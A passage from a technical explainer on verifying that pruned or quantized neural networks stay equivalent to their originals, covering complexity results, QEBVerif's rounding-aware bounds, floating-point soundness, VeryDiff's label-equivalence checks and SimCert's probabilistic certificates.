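A core with few assumptions rules out many branches. For f', the method checks whether each old core is still contradictory with the new weights. If it is, the solver can skip every branch that contains the core. Otherwise, it searches that part of the tree again.

| | Quantized ACAS Xu networks | MNIST networks with 20% of connections pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Old cores still valid | At least 90% in every case | 80–100% in 47.2% of cases, below 20% in 16.7% |
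| Average speedup | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously unresolved cases now settled | 34.2% | 19.0% |

In three of the pruned cases, reusing the old cores misdirected the search and made it much slower than starting fresh. The MNIST networks were also small, with at most 200 hidden neurons.

The speedups are measured against the same basic solver without the old cores, not against a leading verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The researchers chose a basic solver to measure the effect of the cores alone, and they concede that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. They suggest using a faster verifier for the individual cases but did not test how much of the speedup would remain.

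### How hard the problem is in general

The running times are long partly because the problem itself is hard. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and later proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete. A violation can be confirmed quickly given the right hint, and a fast method for finding violations would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be confirmed this way.

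The hint is the pattern of "on" and "off" neurons at the violating input. Linear programs can then quickly determine whether any input produces both that pattern and the violation. The 2021 proof used the input itself as the hint, which leaves a gap because a real-valued input may have no short exact description. Teuber and colleagues later explained how to repair the proof by using the pattern instead.

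The hardness comes from a problem about one network: is there an input for which the input and output together satisfy a given list of linear requirements? This problem is NP-complete because ReLU networks can evaluate logical formulas. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula "p or not q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(q − p − r)

which is 0 only when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0. Adding up many such clauses shows whether an assignment satisfies them all. Finding an assignment that does is 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

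The next step turns the one-network problem into a question about equivalence. Write each requirement as a quantity that must not be positive, and let d(x) be the largest of these quantities. A ReLU network can compute d, because the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a). An input meets all the requirements exactly when d(x) ≤ 0. One simple way to finish is to set ε = 1 and compare

f(x) = 0 with f'(x) = ReLU(1 − d(x))

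If x meets all the requirements, f'(x) is at least 1 and the networks disagree. Otherwise, f'(x) is below 1 and they agree. A fast equivalence checker would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

For Top-1 equivalence, Teuber and colleagues use a network f that always predicts class 1 and a network f' with the scores d(x) and −d(x). f' predicts class 2 only when d(x) is negative, so a tie at d(x) = 0 is not a violation. They therefore first had to prove that the one-network problem remains NP-complete when every requirement is a strict inequality. With a confidence threshold, finding a violation is at least as hard, but their argument that a violation is easy to confirm no longer works, because a linear program cannot express softmax.

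A small change to the construction shows that, in the worst case, the problem remains hard even when f' is only a slight modification of f. Let both networks compute ReLU(1 − d(x)) in their last hidden layer, and let f multiply it by 0 and f' by a small positive number δ. The networks now differ by δ in a single weight. With a tolerance of δ, they still disagree exactly where d(x) ≤ 0. Tracking the difference between the networks does not avoid the hard part, because that difference is δ times the output of an arbitrary network.

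Neither result proves that checking equivalence must take exponential time. A method that ran in polynomial time on every pair of networks would show that P = NP, which no one has proved or disproved. Even a proof that P and NP differ would rule out only polynomial-time methods, not methods that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. The results also concern worst-case pairs of networks, and pairs produced by ordinary compression may be much easier to check.

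## Quantized networks: rounding, clamping and machine arithmetic

The 16-bit experiments with ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and DiffRNN rounded only the weights. A ReLU network with rounded weights is still an ordinary ReLU network, so differential methods apply to it unchanged. Many devices also store the inputs and the output of every neuron as small integers. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives the example of a Tesla driving chip, which stores all of a network's weights and data as 8-bit integers. Integer arithmetic uses much less energy than floating-point arithmetic, but a fully quantized network rounds and clamps values in every layer, so its output moves in steps as the input changes. None of the difference bounds described so far account for this.

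### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point format has Q bits in total, of which F come after the binary point. To store a real number x, the device multiplies it by 2^F, rounds to the nearest integer and clamps the result to the range that Q bits can hold:

x̂ = clamp(round(2^F · x), lowest, highest)

The stored integer x̂ represents the value x̂ / 2^F. It ranges from 0 to 2^Q − 1 in an unsigned format and from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1 in a signed one.

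With Q = 4 and F = 2, an unsigned number can be any multiple of 0.25 from 0 to 3.75:

- 1.3 becomes 5.2, rounds to 5 and stands for 1.25.
- 5 becomes 20, which the clamp reduces to 15, so it stands for 3.75.
- −0.3 becomes −1.2, rounds to −1 and is then raised to 0.

A hidden neuron in a fully quantized network multiplies integer weights by integer inputs and adds up the products exactly. It then rescales the sum, rounds it once, and clamps it between 0 and the largest representable integer. The lower clamp serves as the ReLU. The output layer only rescales its sums.

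A quantized network can differ from the original even where no weight has changed. Suppose a neuron passes on its input, with a weight of 1 in both networks. In the 4-bit format, the neuron in f' can output only multiples of 0.25, so rounding can cause an error of up to 0.125. The upper clamp can cause a larger error. If the neuron in f outputs 5, its counterpart in f' can output at most 3.75, and extra bits after the binary point would barely raise that limit.

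Rounding errors also add up. If 100 neurons feed the next layer through weights of 0.1, and each neuron's output is wrong by up to 0.125, the next sum can be wrong by up to 1.25. The errors often cancel in part, but a proof can't assume this. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example in which they don't cancel at all. A running total starts at 0 and each of D layers adds 1/D to it, so the exact result is 1. If the device rounds the total to a multiple of Δ after every layer, and D is greater than 2/Δ, the total is rounded back to 0 every time. This happens, for example, when Δ = 0.25 and ten layers each add 0.1. The actual error is then 1, not far below the maximum of 1.25 for ten rounding errors of up to 0.125 each.

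### A rounding term at every neuron

QEBVerif compares a fully quantized network with the original, one layer at a time. It starts with the affine rule that ReluDiff uses for differences and adds a term for rounding:

new difference = modified weight × old difference + weight change × reference neuron's value ± half a unit

One unit is 1/2^F, the step between neighbouring values, so half a unit is 0.125 in the 4-bit format and about 0.008 in an 8-bit format with six bits after the binary point. Each neuron rounds only once, after adding up all its connections, so the term appears once per neuron. The output layer doesn't round, so it doesn't need the term.

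The activation step has 18 cases, compared with ReluDiff's nine. A ReLU neuron in f is on, off or unstable. The quantized neuron's input can fall in three zones: below 0, between 0 and the upper limit t, or above t. The computed range of that input may lie within one zone (three states), straddle only 0 or only t (two), or extend across all three zones (one). The quantized neuron therefore has six states, and the pair has 3 × 6 = 18.

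The following table gives the rules for the six cases in which the neuron in f is on. As before, n is the input to that neuron and d is the difference between the two inputs.

| Input to the quantized neuron | Difference after activation |
|---|---|
| Always below 0 | −n |
| Always between 0 and t | d |
| Always above t | t − n |
| May fall below 0 but never exceeds t | max(−n, d) |
| May exceed t but never falls below 0 | min(t − n, d) |
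| May do either | max(−n, min(t − n, d)) |

The fourth row is ReluDiff's rule for a neuron that is on and a counterpart that is unstable. The fifth is the corresponding rule for the upper limit. The quantized neuron can't output more than t, so its output can exceed the reference neuron's by at most t − n.

After applying its rule, QEBVerif also subtracts the two neurons' output ranges and keeps only the values that both calculations allow. Its interval bound at a hidden neuron is therefore never wider than the result of subtracting those ranges.

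### A worked example

The example network in the QEBVerif paper has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)
- output = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

The quantized version uses four bits throughout. Its weights are multiples of 0.25, so 1.2 becomes 1.25, −0.2 becomes −0.25, −0.7 becomes −0.75, 0.8 becomes 0.75, 0.3 becomes 0.25 and 0.7 becomes 0.75. The inputs are integers from 0 to 15. An integer k represents k/15 in the original network and k/16 in the quantized one, so the input values differ slightly before the first layer.

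For the nine inputs within 1 of (9, 6), Zhang and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.067. If the hidden values stay unrounded and only the weights change format, the maximum is 0.044. A checker that ignored the rounding of hidden values could therefore approve a tolerance of 0.05, which the real device violates.

Now let both inputs vary by up to 3, so that x̂₁ runs from 6 to 12 and x̂₂ from 3 to 9. The two input differences lie in [−0.05, −0.025] and [−0.0375, −0.0125]. For the first hidden neuron, the rule gives

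1.25 × [−0.05, −0.025] − 0.25 × [−0.0375, −0.0125] + 0.05 × [0.4, 0.8] − 0.05 × [0.2, 0.6] + [−0.125, 0.125] = [−0.194, 0.133]

The rounding term accounts for about three quarters of the width. This neuron is on in both networks and stays below the upper limit of 3.75, so the activation step leaves the difference unchanged.

For the second hidden neuron, the same calculation gives [−0.204, 0.123]. This neuron is unstable in both networks. Its output in f is at most 0.2, so its output in the other network can be at most 0.2 lower, and the range narrows to [−0.2, 0.123]. The output layer combines the two neurons' ranges into a bound of [−0.245, 0.118]. Without the two rounding terms, the same steps would give about [−0.123, −0.006].

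This region contains only 49 integer inputs, so both outputs can be computed by hand for each one. That calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a true range of −0.152 to 0.002. The two extremes occur at neighbouring inputs. At (6, 8), the second hidden neuron of f' computes 0.094, which rounds to 0. At (6, 9), it computes 0.141, which rounds up to 0.25. The output of f' jumps from 0.0625 to 0.25, while that of f rises only from 0.215 to 0.248.

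The networks are therefore ε-equivalent on these inputs for ε = 0.2, but the interval bound can't prove this because it includes a difference of −0.245.

### Keeping the inputs in the expressions

QEBVerif's symbolic variant keeps linear lower and upper bounds on every neuron in both networks, written in terms of the inputs. It uses DeepPoly's bounds for the original network. Zhang and colleagues designed new ones for the quantized network, because no symbolic analysis of such networks existed. A rounded sum is within half a unit of the exact sum, so rounding only lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound by half a unit. The upper clamp adds a second bend to the activation function's graph, and the tool encloses that bend between two lines, as it does for ReLU.

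To bound a difference, the symbolic variant subtracts one network's expression from the other's, so terms that contain the same input can cancel. It doesn't use the affine rule for differences. On the 49 inputs, this makes one end of the bound better and the other worse:

| Method | Bound on f' − f | Proves ε = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output ranges, then subtraction | −0.264 to 0.330 | No |
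| QEBVerif, interval variant | −0.245 to 0.118 | No |
| QEBVerif, symbolic variant | −0.197 to 0.205 | No |
| Tighter end from each QEBVerif variant | −0.197 to 0.118 | Yes |
| True range | −0.152 to 0.002 | |

The first and fourth rows are again hand calculations. Both variants are sound, so the true difference lies in both ranges, and their intersection proves a property that neither range proves alone.

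### An exact second stage

If the difference bounds are too wide, QEBVerif writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. The original network's ReLUs go in as they do in other exact encodings. Rounding suits this kind of program well, since a rounded value is simply a whole number k with

k − 0.5 ≤ z ≤ k + 0.5

where z is the sum before rounding. (When z is exactly halfway, these constraints allow either neighbour.) The inputs are whole numbers too. The solver then looks for an input at which the difference D has size ε or more, using the identity

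|D| = 2 · max(0, D) − D

If no such input exists, the property holds. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, this stage settles every problem, so Zhang and colleagues call the method complete. They also tried to shorten the search by giving the solver the first stage's difference bounds for hidden neurons as extra constraints.

### What each stage proved

The main experiments used one ACAS Xu network and five MNIST networks, ranging from 310 to 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues made four quantized versions of each, with 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits for weights and hidden values and always 8 bits for inputs. The property covered only the score of the predicted class.

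For MNIST, they took 30 images, let every pixel shift by up to 3 grey levels, and checked each image at five tolerances from 1 to 8. That gives 150 problems for each quantized network. The next table shows how many the first stage proved at 8 bits.

| MNIST network | Separate ranges, then subtraction | Interval variant | Symbolic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
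| 3 × 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The interval variant gets worse quickly as networks get deeper, because every layer adds rounding terms to the ranges it receives. Fewer bits make those terms larger. On the network with three layers of 100 neurons, the symbolic variant proved 92 problems at 10 bits, 70 at 6 bits and only 1 at 4 bits. The 4-bit network classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.7% for the original, so a proof can fail even when the loss of accuracy is small.

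On the ACAS Xu network, the ranking reversed at 4 bits. In the smallest regions, plain subtraction proved 15 of 25 problems and the symbolic variant proved none. At 10 bits, plain subtraction proved none and the symbolic variant proved all 25. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the large 4-bit rounding errors, which accumulate in the symbolic expressions from layer to layer. Plain ranges for the quantized network can't grow this way because the clamp keeps every hidden value between 0 and 3.75.

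The full tool ran on 2,700 problems covering the ACAS Xu network and all the MNIST networks except the largest. Each problem had a one-hour limit, and the solver could use up to 24 processor threads.

| Method | Problems settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic difference bounds only | 1,625 | 60.2% |
| With the mixed-integer stage | 2,313 | 85.7% |
| With hidden difference bounds added as constraints | 2,392 | 88.6% |

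The first row includes only proofs, while the others also include counterexamples. How much the exact stage helped depended on the network. For the 4-bit version of the smallest MNIST network, it raised the number of settled problems from 88 to all 150. For the 6-bit version of the 2 × 512 network, it raised the number from the 102 proved by the first stage to 103, and the extra constraints raised it to 108.

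The success rates need careful interpretation because each input region appears five times, once per tolerance, and some tolerances are very loose. The ACAS Xu network's scores span a range of about 1, and its tolerances went up to 0.4. The largest MNIST network was used only in the first stage, so the evidence for the complete method covers only networks with up to 1,024 hidden neurons.

Some of the ACAS Xu problems could have been solved without a verifier, by testing every input. The property covers only integer inputs, and the network has five, so if each can shift by up to 3, there are at most 7⁵ = 16,807 cases. Even a shift of 13 gives only about 14 million, and running two networks with 300 hidden neurons on all of them should take minutes at most. In those regions, the mixed-integer stage without extra constraints brought the total solved to only 14 of the 25 problems at 4 bits and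 6 of the 25 at 6 bits. Enumeration is infeasible for MNIST, where a shift of 3 in every pixel allows about 10⁶⁶² images.

Zhang and colleagues tried 16 larger ACAS Xu regions from earlier work on verifying these networks. The first stage, which uses difference bounds alone, proved anything in only one of them. On six small and medium-sized regions from that set, adding the mixed-integer stage settled 76 of 120 problems. Adding the hidden difference bounds as constraints reduced the total to 72, so these constraints don't always help.

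QEBVerif still handled much larger networks than its closest predecessor, a 2021 method cited by Zhang and colleagues. That method uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to bound the worst error from quantization. It had been tested only on networks with one input, one output and up to four hidden layers of ten neurons.

Zhang and colleagues also used the tool to test whether quantization error goes together with a loss of robustness. They compared the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the smallest MNIST network on 30 images, each with three sizes of pixel shift. The 8-bit version had smaller errors and kept its labels more reliably, and its errors hardly grew with larger shifts. As the shifts grew, the 4-bit version's errors increased and it kept its labels less reliably. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with coarse rounding, a small change to the input can move a hidden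 value to the next rounding step, and later layers then amplify the jump. Two versions of one small network can't establish a general link, but the jump between (6, 8) and (6, 9) in the worked example shows the mechanism.

### Does a finite number of inputs make the problem easier?

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification is no easier in general for quantized networks, even though they have finitely many possible inputs. It proves that, for networks stored in a fixed number format, it is still NP-complete to decide whether an input and its output can together meet a list of linear requirements. The hardness of equivalence checking follows from this one-network problem.

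One half of that result is easy to see, because a suspected violation is a list of numbers with a fixed number of bits, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. The real-number case needs the longer argument about patterns of "on" and "off" neurons. Finding a violation is still hard, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues showed that a version of the verification problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which suggested that quantization makes verification even harder. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that it contains problems harder than any in NP. Alsmann and colleagues argue that readers misunderstood this result. They attribute the extra difficulty to the richer language that Henzinger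 and colleagues used for requirements, which can refer to individual bits, rather than to quantization.

That seems to be only part of the explanation, because they also prove that the problem stays NP-complete with bit-level requirements if the network is already stored in its final format. The PSPACE-hard version combines such requirements with a network whose precision is specified separately. A short input can then specify an enormous number of bits, since writing the number 1,000,000 takes only seven digits. This doesn't happen when an engineer checks a finished 8-bit network.

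These results concern a single network, not the difference between two. The easy part, checking a suspected counterexample, also applies to the problem QEBVerif addresses, because running both networks on that integer input shows whether it is a violation.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

QEBVerif models the integer arithmetic of the quantized network step by step. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff treat both networks as functions on the real numbers, although computers usually run such networks in floating point. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so almost every operation rounds its result.

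The size of the rounding errors depends on the order of the operations. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 at each step and returns 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a deployed network can return slightly different scores for the same input, even on one machine.

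ReluDiff's outward rounding covers the verifier's rounding errors but, as Teuber and colleagues point out, not those that occur when the network runs. They also say that no available equivalence checker has a principled argument for floating-point soundness. They therefore left the older 16-bit benchmarks out of their experiments with VeryDiff and used pruned networks instead.

The sizes of the errors support that decision. Truncating a weight to 16 bits changes it by less than 0.1%, and a device that also computes in 16 bits rounds each result by up to about 0.05%. A proof over the real numbers would cover the change in the weights but ignore the rounding in the arithmetic, which is of similar size. Pruning makes much larger changes, so rounding matters less there.

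The gap affects verifiers for single networks too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number model of a network and still be wrong about the deployed version. They tested several leading verifiers, and none covered every way a deployed network might run. Verifying at higher precision doesn't help, because it only describes the real-number model more accurately. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier must account for the hardware and software on which a network runs, and argue that this makes verification computationally much harder.

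Their test networks were made to expose the gap, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen by accident. For ordinary networks, the effect on labels may be very small. Rane's full-precision conversions changed no label on the test images, although this doesn't guarantee the same result on other inputs.

A verifier could restore the guarantee by widening the bounds at each neuron to cover the rounding error, much as QEBVerif adds half a unit. A standard result in numerical analysis is that the error of a sum of n products is at most n times the largest relative error of one operation, times the sum of the products' absolute values. This holds for any order of addition, provided that no value becomes too large or too small for the format. For an MNIST neuron with 784 inputs, the bound is about 0.005% of the sum of absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic.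 In 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 38%, which is far too wide to be useful.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem because integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative with a bounded rounding error, which would allow proofs that hold for the deployed network. So although full quantization widens difference bounds, it makes the deployed network's behaviour reproducible, and a verifier can model it exactly.

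QEBVerif itself calculates with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and Szász and colleagues warn that mixed-integer solvers may rely on shortcuts that break soundness. The proof also treats the reference network as a function on real numbers. This matters less if only the quantized network will be deployed, but measurements of the original's accuracy come from a floating-point version.

The model must also match the device in small details, such as how it rounds a number exactly halfway between two integers. In the worked example, the maximum error of 0.067 for inputs within 1 of (9, 6) assumes that halves round up. At (9, 5), the first hidden neuron's sum is exactly 2.5 units. Some systems round halves to the nearest even number, which would give 2 instead of 3 and raise the maximum error to 0.071. A proof for ε = 0.07 that assumes halves round up would therefore be wrong for a device that rounds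 them to even.

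## Proving equal labels, or agreement on most inputs

ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence do not imply each other, so a bound on how far the scores can move is not enough to determine whether two classifiers choose the same class. VeryDiff can check Top-1 equivalence directly. It computes the same three zonotopes as before (Z for the scores of f, Z' for those of f', and D for the difference f' − f), but then solves a set of linear programs instead of comparing D with a tolerance.

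### Searching for a changed label

For each pair of classes k and j, Teuber and colleagues calculate how strongly f' could prefer j at an input where f prefers k. The unknowns are the zonotopes' variables, each between −1 and 1. Written in terms of the scores, the program is:

- maximise f'ⱼ − f'ₖ
- subject to fₖ ≥ fₗ for every other class l
- and f' = f + D for every score

If the maximum is zero or less for every pair, the two networks give equal labels throughout the region. If any maximum is positive, VeryDiff runs both networks on the input the program found. If the labels match there, it splits the region and tries again. Ten classes require 90 maximisations, but the constraints depend only on k, so the solver can reuse work from one j to the next.

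The last constraint is the only place where D is used. A small invented example shows its effect. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let two networks score classes A and B:

- f(x) = (ReLU(2.1x), 1.05)
- f'(x) = (ReLU(2x), 1)

Both networks switch from B to A at x = 0.5, so they are Top-1 equivalent, but the separate zonotopes cannot prove this. At x = 0, they allow f's score for A to be 1.05, equal to its score for B, while the score for A in f' is 0. The program therefore finds that f' could score B higher than A by 1 at an input where f's top label is A.

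Adding the constraint with D reduces this maximum from 1 to 0.048. The proof still fails, because any positive maximum leaves a change of label possible.

Splitting the region at x = 0 makes both ReLUs stable, so the separate zonotopes are exact. In the right half, f's label is A when 2.1x ≥ 1.05, so x is at least 0.5 and f' gives A a score of at least 1. The maximum is now 0, and the proof succeeds with or without D.

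### Why tracking differences does not help

Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without difference tracking on two families of MNIST networks.

| Networks | Queries | Proved with tracking | Proved without | Counterexamples with tracking | Counterexamples without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |
| Pruned only | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |

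Tracking made the results slightly worse on every measure. On queries that both versions settled, the version with tracking typically took about 25% longer. This left it less time to split the region, and these proofs depend on splitting to succeed.

Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limit of differential verification in general, not only of zonotopes. Suppose f prefers class k to class j, perhaps only just, so its lead is at least 0. Suppose also that compression can reduce this lead by up to a. The lead in f' is then at least

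0 − a = −a

This is negative no matter how small a is, so the difference bound does not rule out a change of label. A bound of 0.02 would be excellent for ε-equivalence, but it does not determine which class scores highest where f is nearly tied.

The argument works when a is simply a number. It is too strong as a claim about every kind of difference bound, because a bound that keeps its variables can show that the lead shrinks only where it is large. To see this, move the factor of 1.05 in the example from the hidden layer to the output layer:

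- f(x) = (1.05 × ReLU(2x), 1.05)
- f'(x) = (ReLU(2x), 1)

These are the same two functions as before, but now the hidden neurons are identical. VeryDiff's rules give these neurons a difference of exactly zero, and the linear program's constraints then imply that every score in f is 1.05 times its counterpart in f'. This proves equal labels without splitting, even though compression can reduce A's lead by up to 0.05. Without D, the first attempt fails as before. Pruning rarely rescales all the scores evenly, so this exception does not conflict with the experimental results.

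Difference bounds can also help if f's top output exceeds the others by a wide margin throughout the region. But f' usually has a similar margin there, so the zonotope for f' alone is often enough. A small box around a clearly written digit tends to lie far from any decision boundary, which probably explains why so many Top-1 proofs succeeded without difference tracking. On the retrained networks, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence in 60% of queries without tracking, but ε-equivalence in only 15% even with tracking. Some of the gap is because the Top-1 queries left out the largest regions.

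### Requiring a lead

The remedy is to require equal labels only where f has a lead large enough to absorb the difference. Teuber and colleagues set the lead through a confidence threshold c. A class with softmax confidence of at least c leads every other class by at least ln(c / (1 − c)), so VeryDiff adds this amount to the first constraint of the linear program:

fₖ ≥ fₗ + ln(c / (1 − c))

In the first version of the invented example, requiring a lead of 0.1 lowers the maximum to zero for both pairs of classes, so the proof works with D and without a split. That lead corresponds to a confidence of 0.525 and excludes only the inputs between about 0.45 and 0.55. Without D, the proof needs a lead of 1.05, a confidence of 0.74, which excludes every x between 0 and 1.

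A proof of ε-equivalence also guarantees equal labels on any input it covers where one network's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than 2ε, because no score differs by more than ε between the two networks.

| Confidence threshold c | Guaranteed lead | Tolerance ε that protects the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
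| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.06 |

For ε = 1, the confidence threshold is about 0.88. The 352 MNIST proofs of ε-equivalence on pruned networks therefore also guarantee equal labels for any input in those boxes on which f is more than 88% confident. This holds only if the proof covers all outputs, and NeuroDiff's proofs do not.

The linear program can give a tighter bound than the 2ε argument because it bounds the change in the lead directly. If compression raises two scores by similar amounts, the lead between them hardly changes.

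With more than two classes, some inputs below the confidence threshold c also meet the required lead, which is how the spurious counterexamples on the particle-jet networks arose. These inputs fall less far below the threshold as c rises. For ten classes, the lowest confidence included is 0.5 at c = 0.9 and 0.92 at c = 0.99. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* reports that an earlier approximation by Athavale and colleagues could be off by as much as 0.40 for five classes. VeryDiff's is off by 0.21 for five classes at c = 0.9 and by 0.03 at c = 0.99.

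### Particle-jet networks

The main test of this property used small networks that sort particle jets into five classes, which could help filter data at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The filter must run in real time on custom hardware, so there is a practical reason to prune the networks. Teuber and colleagues started with four networks of 40 to 160 hidden neurons. They removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained for a tenth of an epoch or a full epoch (one pass through the training data), which produced 40 modified networks. Combining these with five box sizes and eight confidence thresholds gave 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute limit.

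| Tool | Proofs |
|---|---|
| VeryDiff with difference tracking | 77 |
| VeryDiff without difference tracking | 73 |
| α,β-CROWN | 18 |

The totals are low mainly because most of the properties were false. VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 queries, which leaves at most 173 that any tool could have proved. Some of the pruned networks no longer worked well. The originals were about 75% accurate, but 17 of the 40 modified networks were below 60%.

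VeryDiff proved more than four times as many queries as α,β-CROWN and was a median of 325 times faster on queries that both proved. Difference tracking contributes little to this lead, since VeryDiff proved 73 queries without it. The encoding may have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because the tool does not accept this kind of output constraint directly and Teuber and colleagues added an extra layer to express it. They also ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread.

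Tracking helps more at the thresholds people would want to use. The seven additional proofs with tracking were for thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999, while the three proofs completed only without it were for 0.9999999. For one network with 10% of its neurons removed, VeryDiff with tracking proved equal labels at c = 0.9 in five minutes. Without tracking, it had covered 19% of the region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits.

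Teuber and colleagues conjecture that tracking helps most at some threshold c between 0.5 and 0.9. As c approaches 0.5, the required lead approaches 0 and the property becomes ordinary Top-1 equivalence. As c approaches 1, few inputs qualify and even loose bounds are enough.

### Can the confidence be trusted?

Softmax confidence may be a poor estimate of how often a network is right. In a well-calibrated network, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct, but many networks are not well calibrated. This seems to undermine a property that depends on a confidence threshold.

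Teuber and colleagues reply that the user already trusts the reference network, including its confidence, and that calibration is a separate problem with its own training methods. This is reasonable as far as the proof is concerned, because the property compares f' with f. Poor calibration therefore cannot make a proven agreement false, though it does change which inputs the proof covers.

An overconfident reference network reaches the threshold more often, so the property covers more inputs and is harder to prove. An underconfident one has the opposite effect. If f gives the scores (4, 0), its confidence is 0.98. Halving all its scores leaves every label unchanged but reduces this confidence to 0.88, so a property with c = 0.9 no longer covers the input. If f never reaches the threshold, the property holds trivially, even when the labels of f are trusted. An engineer can check for this problem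 by counting how many real inputs reach the threshold.

Excluding inputs below the confidence threshold loses little if the network's answers on them were unreliable anyway. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) gives some indirect evidence for this. For the image classifier ResNet-50, accuracy was 30.1% on inputs where the original and quantized networks gave dissimilar outputs, compared with 70.8% on the others. Three other architectures showed a similar gap. The paper grouped inputs by output similarity rather than by f's confidence, so its results don't show how well a confidence threshold would pick out the same inputs.

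A weaker, two-sided property would require equal labels only where both networks are confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* introduces this condition for one network given two slightly different inputs. Its tool, TwoSafe, adds a second lead constraint to the same linear program. For a human activity network with 561 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, TwoSafe proved the two-sided property in 11 seconds for a confidence threshold of 0.9 and input shifts of up to 0.01. It timed out after two hours on the one-sided property.

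A verifier could use the same idea to compare f with f'. For both to reach 0.9 confidence in different classes, the lead would have to change by at least 4.39, twice as much as under the one-sided rule. This would suit software that has a person review low-confidence answers from f' before anyone acts on them.

### Certifying a share of the region

A confidence threshold excludes low-confidence inputs. SimCert, from Li and colleagues, instead lets the networks disagree anywhere in the region, as long as their scores stay within ε of each other on at least a fraction γ of its volume.

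Like NeuroDiff, SimCert first bounds the difference between the networks' outputs from above and below with linear functions of the inputs. It then treats the inputs as independent random variables and calculates each function's mean and variance. It uses these to limit how often the upper function can exceed ε and how often the lower one can fall below −ε. Subtracting both limits from 100% gives, without any sampling, a minimum share of the input region on which the networks' outputs must differ by at most ε.

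To limit the exceptions, SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality. If a linear function has variance V and its mean is a distance s below ε, the share of inputs on which it exceeds ε is at most

exp(−s² / (2V + 2Ms/3))

where M limits how far the function can deviate from its mean. An earlier method for single networks, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which takes account of the range of each input but not the variance.

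Li and colleagues illustrate the improvement with one input x, uniform on [−1, 1], and a tolerance of 0.5. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality certifies agreement on 13.9% of the region and Bernstein's on 23.6%.

Both figures are far below what the two linear functions already prove. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower function stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.556, which is 77.8% of the interval. In this example, simple arithmetic proves a percentage more than three times as high as SimCert's inequality does.

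Bernstein's and Hoeffding's inequalities are more useful with many inputs, where an exact calculation is harder and extreme combinations are rare. Suppose 30 independent inputs can each shift the difference by up to 0.01 in either direction. The difference reaches its worst case of 0.3 only when all 30 inputs are at their extremes together. Bernstein's inequality bounds the difference by 0.18 on at least 99.99% of the region, while Hoeffding's bounds it by 0.24.

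This calculation uses the standard form of the inequality for sums, where M is the largest deviation caused by a single input. Li and colleagues define M as the largest deviation of the whole linear function. Then the limit on exceptions never falls below about 22% unless the function stays within ε everywhere, so SimCert could not certify a share such as 99.99% without a worst-case proof. The reported results at 99.99% presumably used the standard form.

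The assumption that the inputs are independent matters just as much. If the 30 inputs always rise and fall together, the difference exceeds 0.18 on 40% of inputs instead of 0.01%. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly related, so a certificate for independent pixel changes doesn't apply to changes in lighting, for example.

Li and colleagues looked for the largest change to selected pixels at which they could still certify agreement. The next table shows these changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, for pruned CIFAR-10 classifiers when 30 pixels vary.

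| Share pruned | Tolerance | All inputs (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs (PROVEN's inequality) | 99.99% of inputs (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

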